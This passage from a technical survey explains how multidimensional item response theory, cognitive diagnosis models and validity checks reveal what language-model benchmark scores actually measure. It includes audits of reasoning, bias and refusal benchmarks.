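The mix of abilities that a score reflects can change between low and high scores if harder questions depend on a different ability. Suppose a benchmark has fifty easy questions that mostly require knowledge and fifty hard ones that mostly require reasoning. A model that gains ten points by going from 30 to 40 has probably improved in knowledge, while one that gains ten points by going from 70 to 80 has probably improved in reasoning.

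Reckase reports that the meaning of a score varies in this way whenever the items' difficulty is related to their content, whether the score is the number of correct answers or an ability estimate from a one-ability model. He adds that methods which summarise the whole test at once, such as factor analysis, cannot detect this variation.

Ackerman and Ma show an extreme case from a 101-item graduate admissions test that gave one total score for sections on analytic reasoning, logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Differences between scores from 0 to 35 mostly reflected one of two abilities, mainly the one behind analytic reasoning. Differences from 35 to 80 reflected the other ability, and those from 85 to 100 reflected the first again. A ten-point advantage therefore reflected different abilities in different parts of the scale.

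Ordinary tests can have a milder version of the problem. Reckase and colleagues compared five forms of the ACT mathematics test, an American college admissions exam. The forms generally measured the same things, so a student's result would not depend much on which form they took. But two dimensions were needed to describe the answers, and the meaning of a score depended on where it fell on the scale.

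In *Unidimensional calibrations and interpretations of composite traits for multidimensional tests*, Leucht and Miller (1992) proposed a compromise in which they first grouped items that measured similar blends of abilities, then fitted a separate one-ability model to each group. In simulated data, this made scores easier to interpret with almost no loss of fit. The method would help with the benchmark of easy knowledge questions and hard reasoning questions, but not with a test made up entirely of iodine questions, which would all fall into one group.

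### Differential item functioning

A hidden second ability can also show up when evaluators compare groups. An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another group of equal estimated ability. Around 1990, Ackerman and several other psychometricians proposed that DIF arises when an item measures a second, unintended ability and the groups differ in that ability even when they are equal in the intended one.

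Suppose an evaluator wants to measure knowledge of the history of science in two families of models. Both families have an average history ability of 0, but the first averages 1 at knowing its own cutoff and the second averages −1. On an iodine question with a difficulty of 0 and weights of 1 for history and 0.8 for the cutoff, an average model from the first family has a 69% chance of answering correctly, and one from the second has a 31% chance. On a pure history question of the same difficulty, both have a 50% chance. If the families were equally good at knowing their cutoffs, the iodine question would show no DIF, but it would still measure that ability too.

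Ackerman and Ma demonstrate this with a ten-item test in which nine items mainly measured the intended ability and the tenth mainly measured another. When the groups had identical distributions of both abilities, the tenth item showed no DIF. When one group was better at the second ability, the one-ability model gave the same item a difficulty of −2.30 for that group and 1.73 for the other.

The direction of the advantage can also vary with ability. In another of their examples, the two abilities had a correlation of 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other, with the same averages. The group with the higher correlation is likely to be better at the second ability among people who are strong in the intended one, and worse at it among people who are weak in the intended one. The item therefore favors that group at the top of the scale and the other group at the bottom, and an overall comparison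 could miss both effects.

The two conditions may not cover every case. Ackerman and Ma add that DIF can occur between groups with identical abilities if they solve problems in different ways. With language models, this might happen between a model family that writes out its reasoning and one that answers immediately.

DIF methods also have a serious weakness when every question is compound. Many of them compare test-takers who have the same total score, assuming they have the same ability. On a test of thirty iodine questions with the weights above, a model from the first family with abilities of 0 for history and 1 for its cutoff has a weighted sum of 0.8. A model from the second family with abilities of 1.6 and −1 has the same sum. The two models are equally likely to answer each question correctly, so a comparison based on total scores would find no DIF, even though the second model knows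 much more history.

Evaluators therefore need some purer questions to match the models on. Shealy and Stout, who developed one of the standard DIF methods, recommended matching on items that measure only the intended ability. With plain questions about dates, the evaluator could match the two families on history and see that the iodine questions were harder for the second family.

### What item-total correlations can detect

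The most familiar check on an item is its item-total correlation, which measures whether test-takers who get the item right also tend to do well on the test. Analysts usually leave the item out of the total. If an item's answer key is wrong, its correlation will often be low or negative, because the strongest test-takers are marked wrong.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, measured how well the item-total correlation and many other statistics find bad questions in AI benchmarks. They used lists of questions that earlier studies had identified as bad because of wrong answer keys, faulty grading, ambiguity or a mismatch with the intended capacity. For each statistic, they calculated the chance that it would rank a random bad question as more suspicious than a random good one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.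 The item-total correlation scored 0.79 on high-school mathematics and 0.87 on both GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many fields.

Checking each question's correlation with the rest of the test helps find questions that are unlike the others, but it can't detect a fault that all the questions share. Suppose models vary equally and independently in their knowledge of dates and of their own cutoffs, and ignore random error. In a test of 29 pure date questions and one iodine question that depends equally on both abilities, the iodine question stands out because its correlation with the rest is only 0.71. In a test of 29 iodine questions and one pure date question, the pure question has the correlation of 0.71, so an analyst who removed the least consistent item would remove the only one that measured a single ability.

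Hardy and colleagues propose a new statistic for pairs of questions. It measures how much of the variation in one question's results can be predicted from the other's, assuming that success on one never makes success on the other less likely, and it is negative when the two are negatively related. It did better on high-school mathematics, at 0.91, and about the same on the other two benchmarks. But for questions marked right or wrong, it reduces to the squared correlation with the correlation's sign kept, so it can't detect a shared fault either. Hardy and colleagues also caution that it does not show why a question is inconsistent with the rest, and that it may flag too many questions if a test measures several strong dimensions.

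### Is one dimension enough for language models?

This would matter less if language models differed mainly in one way, as Hardy and colleagues suggest they might. They write that human abilities usually have several dimensions, but today's language models all learn first by predicting the next piece of Internet text. They hypothesise that this shared objective dominates performance even after later training, so one ability may be enough to describe the models, or may at least far outweigh any others.

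Language models' abilities may be strongly correlated because larger models trained on more text tend to improve at many things at once. But a shared training objective does not guarantee this, because the dimensions in a table of scores come from differences between models, and developers can train heavily on different skills.

The researchers say they validate the assumption on MMLU, but their reported MMLU results are about finding bad questions. Those results show that most questions rank the models in a similar enough order for inconsistent ones to stand out, but not how much a second ability would improve the description. The method would work just as well if every question measured the same blend of abilities.

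The two planning abilities that Huang and colleagues found are evidence against a single dimension, but the evidence is weak because the study compared only a few models. Still, if planning puzzles alone can require two dimensions, a benchmark that mixes chemistry, arithmetic and self-knowledge could easily require more.

A single score is enough for many purposes if one dimension dominates. Revelle and Condon (2025), in *unidim*, point out that the Wechsler intelligence tests for children clearly measure several things but are dominated by a single factor, so a single score is still useful. Some statistical tests deliberately allow for this, such as the one described in *Assessing Essential Dimensionality*, which is highly sensitive to major abilities but insensitive to relatively minor ones. That suits ranking models overall, but someone diagnosing a failure may need to know about a minor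 ability.

Suppose knowledge of dates and knowledge of one's own cutoff have a correlation of 0.9 across models. One dimension then accounts for 95% of the variance in the two abilities, and most analysts would be happy to report a single score. But if the abilities are normally distributed, about five models on a leaderboard of a hundred would still have a gap of at least 0.88 standard deviations between the two abilities, and a single score would be misleading about their strengths.

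The argument from a shared objective is also weakest for questions about the model itself. Most of a model's training text was written before the model existed, so the model learns little about its own cutoff from predicting that text, beyond what it can infer from the latest events mentioned. It may know the exact date only because its developer supplied it. Two models with the same general ability could then get very different scores on the iodine questions because only one developer supplied the date.

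## Estimating separate abilities from a table of right and wrong answers

An evaluator can try to recover separate abilities from a table that has a row for each model and a column for each item, with each cell showing whether the model answered correctly. The evaluator chooses how many abilities to assume, and a computer finds the abilities and item properties that make the table most probable. The evaluator then has to work out what those abilities are.

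Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, fitted such a model to an unusually large table of results from 65 models on 109,564 items. They chose the number of abilities using parallel analysis, which keeps a dimension only if it explains more variance than the corresponding dimension of random data. This left three dimensions, the first of which explained almost 70% of the variance.

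Estimating three abilities instead of one made little difference when the researchers predicted a new model's score on a task from a sample of its answers to that task. With 16 answers, the average error was 5.46 percentage points for the three-ability model and 5.39 for the one-ability model. With 128 answers, the errors were 3.38 and 3.41. The two extra abilities helped more with tasks that the new model had not attempted.

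### Exploratory MIRT names its abilities afterwards

In exploratory MIRT, every item may depend on every ability. The analyst names the abilities after fitting the model, by looking at which items have large weights on each one. However, many different sets of abilities fit the answers equally well.

Suppose again that model A has a knowledge ability of 2 and a reasoning ability of 0, and model B has the reverse. On a question with weights of 1 for knowledge and 0.5 for reasoning, their weighted sums are 2 and 1. An analyst could instead describe the models by their overall strength, (knowledge + reasoning)/√2, and their leaning toward knowledge, (knowledge − reasoning)/√2. A has 1.41 on both, while B has 1.41 for strength and −1.41 for leaning. If the question's weights become 1.06 for strength and 0.35 for leaning, the sums are still 2 and 1.

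The same conversion works for every item, so no set of answers could favor one description over the other. Geometrically, the second description rotates the axes by 45°, and any other angle would fit just as well. (The conjunctive rule doesn't allow this, because each ability has its own curve.)

Analysts usually choose the rotation that gives each item large weights on as few abilities as possible. This works well if the test contains pure items, because the axes can line up with them. Krumdick and colleagues added a similar preference by penalising nonzero weights. In both cases the preference comes from the analyst, and the answers don't support it.

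Fits can disagree even after they are rotated to match. In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained IRTNet, an exploratory model with hundreds of unnamed dimensions, on the same data. The language models' estimated abilities on each dimension had an average correlation of zero between runs. After the researchers rotated the runs to match as closely as possible, the average correlation rose to 0.43 with 232 dimensions but only 0.10 with 1,024. A model with so many dimensions can probably fit the same table in many quite different ways.

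### Confirmatory MIRT fixes the structure beforehand

In confirmatory MIRT, the analyst states in advance which items depend on which abilities and sets the other weights to zero. For example, questions that test only knowledge of discoveries would have zero weight on a model's knowledge of its own cutoff. Rotating the axes would make those weights nonzero, so fixing them at zero rules out the rotation.

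The zeros also let the analyst test the structure against the data. Suppose that, among models with the same knowledge of dates, those that know their cutoffs do better on some of the date questions. The structure can't account for this difference, so it will fit poorly and the analyst will have to revise it.

A structure can fit the data well even if its abilities are mislabelled. If some models refuse to name a cutoff year because they are unsure of it, the ability labelled "knows its cutoff" may partly be willingness to commit to an answer. The statistics will be the same under either label as long as the same questions depend on the ability.

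### The Q-matrix and the DINA model

Cognitive diagnosis models also start from a stated structure, but in their classical form they treat each capacity as something a test-taker either has or lacks. A capacity treated in this way is an attribute. The structure is a Q-matrix, a table stating which attributes each item requires:

| Question | Date of discovery | Own cutoff | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
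| How many years before your training cutoff was iodine discovered? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In what year did Courtois discover iodine? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In what year does your training data end? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What is 2025 minus 1811? | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The DINA model ("deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate") applies the conjunctive rule to these attributes:

$$\eta = \prod_k \alpha_k^{q_k}, \qquad P = (1-s)^{\eta}\, g^{1-\eta}$$

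Here $\alpha_k$ is 1 if the test-taker has attribute $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $q_k$ is the entry for attribute $k$ in the item's row of the Q-matrix. The product $\eta$ is 1 only if the test-taker has every attribute the item requires. The slip parameter, $s$, is the chance of a wrong answer from someone who has all the required attributes, and the guess parameter, $g$, is the chance of a right answer from someone who lacks at least one.

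Suppose every question in the table has a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.05. A model that can recall dates but not its cutoff, and can subtract, has attributes 1, 0 and 1. On the iodine question, $\eta = 1 \times 0 \times 1 = 0$, so its chance of a right answer is 5%. A model with none of the attributes also has a 5% chance, and a model with all three has a 90% chance.

Diagnosis works backward from answers to attributes. Three attributes allow eight profiles. If all eight are equally likely beforehand and a model gets the iodine question wrong, the chance that it has every attribute falls from 12.5% to 1.5%, and the chance of each other profile rises to about 14%. If the model also gets the pure cutoff question wrong but the other two pure questions right, the chance that it lacks only the cutoff attribute is 88%, and nearly all the evidence for that diagnosis comes from the pure questions.

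DINA describes language models crudely because it treats each attribute as either present or absent, and a model that states its cutoff correctly 60% of the time fits neither description. DINA also assumes that lacking one attribute is as bad as lacking all of them, which may be wrong. Arda and colleagues describe a puzzle about trading books that requires tracking both the order of events and who holds what. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, models with only one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, depending on which skill they had, and models with neither solved it 10% of the time. DINA would predict the same rate for all three groups that lacked at least one skill.

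Another item is described as needing either the skill of meeting word counts or the skill of writing dialogue in Urdu, but not both. Models with only the word-count skill got it right 97% of the time, while models with only the Urdu dialogue skill got it right 42% of the time. The item therefore seems to depend mainly on meeting word counts.

### When the attributes can be separated

A quantity is identifiable if two different values of it would always predict different data. If it isn't, no number of test-takers is enough to estimate it. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, worked out exactly when this holds for DINA with a known Q-matrix. They credit Xu and Zhang (2016) with showing that two conditions are necessary:

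- For each attribute, at least one item requires that attribute alone.
- At least three items require each attribute.

Gu and Xu added a third condition, that no two attributes have identical columns in the Q-matrix after one pure item for each attribute is set aside. Together, the three conditions are necessary and sufficient for estimating each item's slip and guess probabilities and the share of test-takers with each profile.

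A test made only of questions like the iodine one fails the first condition. Every row of its Q-matrix is 1, 1, 1, so $\eta$ is 0 on every item for all seven incomplete profiles. A model that lacks only knowledge of its cutoff and a model that lacks only subtraction therefore have the same chance of success on every question. An evaluator could estimate only how many models have all three attributes, no matter how many questions and models were included.

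Estimation requires three items because two would leave more unknowns than the data can determine. Three pure date questions have eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers. The shares of the patterns must add up to 1, so only seven are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the share of models that know their dates, and a slip rate and a guess rate for each question. Two questions would give only three free shares for five unknowns.

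If an evaluator adds one pure question for each attribute to a hundred iodine questions, the test meets the first two conditions but still fails the third, because every iodine question requires all the attributes. The iodine questions can identify the models that have every attribute. For any other model, a right answer to the only pure date question could come from knowledge or a lucky guess, and no other question helps to tell which. Two pure questions per attribute plus a single iodine question would meet all three conditions.

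Three attributes could be estimated separately using one pure question per attribute plus three questions that each combine a different pair. Six questions is the minimum for three attributes according to *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018), which proves that its conditions are enough even when the Q-matrix, the table of which attributes each question requires, also has to be estimated. This minimum assumes unlimited test-takers, so a practical test needs many more questions.

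*Theorems and Methods of a Complete Q Matrix With Attribute Hierarchies* points out that if one attribute is a prerequisite for another, it may not be possible to write a question that requires only the later one. For example, a question can't test whether a model applies its cutoff correctly without also requiring the model to know the cutoff.

Giving an item several marks eases the requirement on how often each attribute must appear. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models* (2023) applies its conditions to scoring categories, so each attribute must appear in at least three categories, which can come from as few as two items. Each attribute still needs a category that tests it alone.

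These theorems are about attributes that a test-taker either has or lacks. If abilities come in degrees, compound questions whose parts vary in difficulty can provide some information about the parts. For example, a model that is weak on dates should fail more often when the discovery is obscure. But someone still has to judge which part made each question hard before naming the ability.

### Three diagnoses of language models

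Researchers have used these methods to produce detailed skill profiles of language models. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities. Some are areas of knowledge, such as geometry, and others are processes, such as multi-step problem solving. A language model drafted the list and the Q-matrix. Experts reviewed the whole list but checked only a 10% sample of the Q-matrix.

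The researchers then estimated the abilities of 41 models from their answers to three mathematics benchmarks, and used the estimates to predict whether the models would answer new questions correctly. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.50. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.89 for new questions from the same benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 for questions from another benchmark.

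SkillEval, a system by Arda and colleagues, covers 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks in mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to list the skills each question required, which produced 13,276 different descriptions. They grouped these into 100 skills by similarity of meaning, then fitted a neural network in which each question could depend only on its listed skills. The named skills had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs, making them far more stable than IRTNet's dimensions.

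Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, applied DINA to the answers of 2,765 models on 903 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark. They converted the text of each problem and its solution into a list of numbers, sorted the problems into 28 groups with similar lists, and treated each group as one attribute. They could then use the models' answers to revise the Q-matrix, for instance by adding a second attribute to a problem.

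The starting Q-matrix therefore gives every problem exactly one attribute, so it meets the need for pure items only by assumption. That assumption is risky for olympiad-style problems, many of which take several steps. The method can use the models' answers to correct the matrix, but it has a lot to estimate, since 28 attributes allow about 268 million profiles, almost 100,000 for every model in the study.

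### What predicting new answers shows

Good predictions are only weak evidence that the named abilities are real, partly because some questions are harder than others for nearly every model.

The 35-ability framework gives every new question the same default difficulty. Zhang, Gong and colleagues compare it against a one-ability model, which therefore predicts the same chance of success on every question for a given language model and must have an AUC of exactly 0.50. Their method can do better because each new question comes with a list of required abilities. If questions labelled "calculus" are harder for all language models, the labels will improve the predictions even if no language model has any particular strength or weakness.

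The SkillEval results suggest that this effect can be large. For 200 new models, the system predicted individual answers with an AUC of 0.68 when it had none of their answers and used the same average profile for all of them. With 7,618 answers from each model, the AUC was 0.69. The answers helped more in predicting whole benchmark scores, reducing the average error from 9.5 to 4.2 percentage points, but knowing a model's overall strength would also reduce that error.

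Changing the number of skills also barely affected predictions. The AUC stayed between 0.716 and 0.721 whether the researchers used 50 skills or 500, so it can't show which list of skills is right. IRTNet, whose dimensions changed from run to run, predicted results on new questions better than SkillEval did, with an AUC of up to 0.754 compared with 0.722.

Arda and colleagues ran a more demanding check on the names by testing whether a model's estimated level of a skill predicted its accuracy on new questions for that skill, after controlling for its general ability. The average correlation was 0.35, but it was still 0.22 when they shuffled the skill labels among questions from the same benchmark. Controlling for accuracy on each of the five benchmarks reduced the original correlation to 0.135, and controlling for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 subtasks reduced it to 0.021. The 100 skills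 therefore add almost no information about a model beyond its subtask scores. Some subtasks may well correspond to real skills, but then an evaluator could report the subtask scores without using a Q-matrix.

The profiles also transferred poorly. When the researchers trained SkillEval on three benchmarks and tested it on the other two, the AUC was 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. Fifteen skills did not appear in the training questions, but most of the questions in both test benchmarks used only skills that did.

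The profiles can still help choose which model should answer a question. SkillEval chose a model for each question and got 65.7% right, compared with 61.6% for always using the model that did best on the training questions. But this only requires predicting which model will succeed, so it doesn't show that the profiles can explain why a model failed, which someone diagnosing a failure needs to know.

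### When a language model writes the Q-matrix

The diagnosis also depends on the Q-matrix being right. Three engineers checked 780 of SkillEval's links between skills and questions and accepted 84%. Arda and colleagues acknowledge that this check tests only whether the listed skills are needed, so it can't detect needed skills that were left out. Missing skills are the greater danger for compound items. If the iodine question's row omitted knowledge of the cutoff, the fit would attribute failures of self-knowledge to history or arithmetic.

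The instructions to GPT-4o-mini ruled out general labels such as "reading comprehension" and "logical reasoning", along with any label that would apply to more than 15% of a benchmark's questions. This was meant to make the skills specific, but it necessarily leaves out the demands that most questions share.

The labels also depended on what the labelling model saw. When the researchers ran it twice on the same questions, the two sets of labels had a word overlap of 0.73, where 1 would be identical. When they also showed it the solutions, the overlap was only 0.37. Another language model, asked to compare the labels, rated neither set better overall. Some of the grouping is odd. The skill named "Quadratic Formula" covers 451 questions, including one about finding the greatest value of (a + b)/a over given ranges of a and b, which doesn't need the formula.

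The answers alone may not reveal which Q-matrix is best. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared matrices using about 614 students' answers to a 26-question thermodynamics test. Experts had already drawn 76 links between the questions and the misconceptions they could reveal. The labels that GPT-5 was most confident about included only 41 of those links and added 52 others. Yet GPT-5's best matrix predicted the students' answers better than the experts' matrix did, with an AUC of 0.780 versus 0.717.

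Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-5, agreed with the experts even less, yet its best matrix also fit better than theirs, at 0.752. If such different matrices can all fit well, a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them. GPT-5 may have identified misconceptions that the experts missed, but as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues say, better fit does not establish cognitive validity.

### Too few test-takers, and too similar

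Psychometricians usually have thousands of students, while researchers who study language models often have only a few dozen models, many of them related. Krumdick and colleagues note that most of the thousands of models on one popular leaderboard derive from a small set of base models. SkillEval's 3,811 models probably include many near-duplicates too, so they provide much less information than 3,811 independent test-takers would.

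Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, found that estimates from a small table can be very unreliable. They fitted statistical models with two and three abilities to 15 benchmarks. For most of them, they had answers from only 12 language models, chosen to cover a wide range of overall ability. They ran each estimation several times and compared the runs using $\hat{R}$, a statistic that is close to 1 when the runs agree. By the usual standard, values above 1.05 indicate a problem.

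Of the 30 fits, 28 were above 1.05, and many were above 1.5. The two exceptions, which don't form a pattern, were the two-ability fit for the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the three-ability fit for the 2025 edition. One-ability fits to the same benchmarks never went above 1.02.

These benchmarks may still measure more than one ability. If the fits left the axes free to rotate, separate runs could produce different rotations, so that every weight differed even though the predictions were the same. But whatever the cause, an evaluator can't identify an ability from weights that change between runs.

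Correlated abilities make the shortage of models worse, because only models that are stronger in one ability than the other help to separate the two. If a study has few such models, removing two or three could change the result. Adding fifty more models from the same families might not help much, but deliberately including models with uneven training could.

### Whether subscores add anything to the total

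Even when two abilities are real and the fit is stable, separate scores may not be worth reporting. A subscore, which covers only the part of a test that measures one capacity, uses fewer questions than the total score, so it is noisier. Meijer, Boevé and colleagues (2018), in *Corrigendum*, cite an average reliability of only 0.38 (1 would mean no measurement error) for subtests of about 19 questions.

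*The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* explains a test for this that Haberman proposed. Imagine the score a test-taker would get on the subtest if there were no measurement error. The observed subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts that true subscore better than the observed total does. *IRT scoring procedures for TIMSS data* gives a version of the test as a ratio:

$$\text{VAR} = \frac{r_s}{r_{sx}^2\, r_x}$$

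Here $r_s$ and $r_x$ are the reliabilities of the subscore and the total, and $r_{sx}$ is the correlation between the two scores after correcting for measurement error. The subscore adds information beyond the total if the ratio is above 1.

Suppose a benchmark has a subscore from pure questions about the model's own cutoff, with a reliability of 0.80, and a total score with a reliability of 0.95. If the corrected correlation is 0.95, the ratio is 0.80/(0.95² × 0.95) = 0.93, and the total is a better guide than the subscore to how well a model knows its cutoff. If the correlation is 0.70, the ratio is 1.72, and the subscore is well worth reporting. The lower correlation seems quite possible, since a model may know its cutoff only because its developer supplied it.

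A subscore can fail this test even when a two-factor model fits the data better than a one-factor model. *Polish translation and validation of the student satisfaction and self-confidence in learning* reports on a questionnaire that 827 healthcare students completed. A model with separate factors for satisfaction and self-confidence fitted better than a single-factor model. But the total score predicted true satisfaction with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for the satisfaction subscore. For self-confidence, the figures were 0.90 for the total score and 0.71 for the subscore.

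How the evaluator groups the questions also matters, because a sensible list of topics may hide differences that another grouping would reveal. In TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science, countries' scores on the official content areas correlate above 0.95, so the areas give much the same information. When researchers instead grouped mathematics questions based on students' answers, the correlations between countries' subscores ranged from 0.15 to about 0.6.

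## What audits of existing AI benchmarks have found

Designers often intend a single benchmark to cover several capacities. To choose benchmarks for their review, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

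61.2% of the benchmarks were designed to measure a composite of several abilities, such as "agentic capabilities", which includes recognising what a user wants and producing structured output. Designers can test a composite with separate questions for each part, so this figure is not the share of benchmarks that consist of compound items. The percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two experts reading the same paper averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

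In 21.1% of the benchmarks, at least some questions required answers in a set format, such as JSON, and in 8.6% all of them did. A model can work out the right answer and still be marked wrong for a missing bracket.

Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure the parts of a composite separately. If a benchmark requires knowledge it isn't meant to measure, they recommend testing that knowledge first, then adjusting the scores so that models don't lose marks for lacking it. They also recommend testing formatting skills separately and allowing retries.

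A review of papers can show what designers wanted to measure. Finding out what the scores actually reflect requires the models' answers.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Most audits of AI benchmarks rely on two ideas from the social sciences. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same capacity, and discriminant validity if they correlate less strongly with scores on tests of different capacities.

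Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that scores above average on one should also score above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlated just as strongly with scores on a history quiz, there would be little reason to say that MATH measures mathematical ability in particular.

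Compound items can pass the first check easily. Two benchmarks made up of iodine questions would correlate almost perfectly, because both measure the same blend of chemistry, self-knowledge and subtraction. The second check is more informative, because both benchmarks would also correlate with plain tests of dates and of the model's cutoff.

Campbell and Fiske, who developed these checks in 1959, recommended measuring each capacity with each method. Suppose an evaluator tests both arithmetic and history with multiple-choice questions and with free-response questions. If the two multiple-choice tests correlate more strongly with each other than the two arithmetic tests do, the scores depend more on the method than on the capacity.

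### Comparing 56 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied these checks to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks were designed to test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were designed to test safety, including bias, privacy and refusing harmful requests. The study grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly.

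Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too close together, and another four because their rankings differed from those in HELM, a large collection of benchmark results from Stanford. The average correlation with HELM's rankings was 0.25 on the second four and 0.74 on ten others. These numbers are rough because only three models appeared in both datasets. The four benchmarks whose rankings differed from HELM's all required free responses that exactly matched a label, and HELM's prompts included worked examples while those of Desai and colleagues did not. The rankings therefore probably depended partly on whether a model happened to answer in the expected format.

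Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, those for reasoning and knowledge showed convergent validity but little discriminant validity. Reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Many safety benchmarks lacked even convergent validity, correlating weakly or negatively with others meant to measure the same thing.

The researchers then looked at individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one IRT model with a single ability for both and another with a separate ability for each. They used AUC to compare how well the two models predicted held-out answers. Separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Two reasoning benchmarks therefore differed slightly more from each other than from knowledge benchmarks.

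These small increases don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Much of the AUC comes from estimating which questions are hard, which both versions do. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because the researchers calculated them by resampling questions, not models, and there were only 53 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data that standard IRT methods were designed for.

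The two analyses seem to give conflicting results on refusal. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks reward it for answering harmless ones that look harmful. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, which suggests that both measure a single trait, readiness to refuse, and score it in opposite directions. But the item-level analysis supported separate abilities more strongly for this pairing than for any other, with an increase of 0.062.

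The formula may explain the disagreement. It assumes that more of an ability always raises the chance of success, so it can't represent a trait that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason when comparing them with capability benchmarks. If they didn't also reverse the over-refusal scores, the formula alone could account for the 0.062.

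### Scoring methods and a bias benchmark

Benchmarks can also correlate because they use the same scoring method. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared concept and a shared format each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free response scored by exact match, and free response scored by another language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept.

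The two are hard to separate completely, since most refusal benchmarks in the study used a language model as judge. One exception was a multiple-choice version of the refusal benchmark SGBench. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of other refusal benchmarks, as one would expect if format matters.

The study also examined BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or reasoning badly about what the passage supports. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

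### Allowing for model size

Correlations between benchmarks may be high simply because the models differ so much in size. Desai and colleagues included models from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Similarly, vocabulary and shoe size are strongly correlated among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age.

Kearns proposes a way to deal with this. The starting point is a standard factor model,

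$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is a list of one model's benchmark scores, $f$ is a shorter list of its latent abilities, and $e$ is measurement error. The table $L$ contains the loadings, which show how strongly each score depends on each ability. The two validity checks then become conditions on $L$. Benchmarks intended to measure mathematics should have positive loadings on the same ability, and other benchmarks should have smaller loadings on it.

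Earlier researchers who fitted such models often found one dominant ability, which Kearns argues was largely a stand-in for size. In a 2023 study of 29 language models by Burnell and colleagues, the ability that explained the most variance correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. In a 2024 study of 591 language models, Ilić and Gignac found a general ability that explained 65.6% of the variance in scores, and size explained 25% of the variance in that ability.

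Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets a language model's size influence its abilities, which in turn influence its scores. On results from a public leaderboard, it removed the dominant factor and fitted better than the standard model after allowing for complexity. On benchmarks left out of the fit, it also predicted scores better than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size.

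This makes the remaining abilities easier to interpret, but size accounted for only about half the variance in the first study's main ability (a correlation of 0.70) and a quarter in the second's. Training data and methods could also make models better or worse at many things at once. If so, mathematics and history scores could remain correlated among models of the same size, even though they depend on different abilities.

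### Safety scores that reflect reasoning

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, uses multidimensional item response theory to analyze 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ai2 did not specify in advance what each benchmark measured. It found two main dimensions, which it named general reasoning and safety, and found them again each time it repeated the analysis.

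| Benchmark | Intended target | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary, and the safety dimension appears to be reversed, since most safety benchmarks have correlations near −0.9 with it. A strongly negative number in the last column therefore indicates a close relationship to safety.

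BBQ scores are almost unrelated to the safety dimension but strongly related to reasoning, which agrees with Desai and colleagues' finding. BBQ may still measure bias. If the 100 models were about equally prone to stereotypes, their scores would differ mostly because of reasoning, even though a biased model would still lose marks. All the models dated from March 2025 or earlier. Newer models reason much better, so differences in bias could account for more of the variation in their scores.

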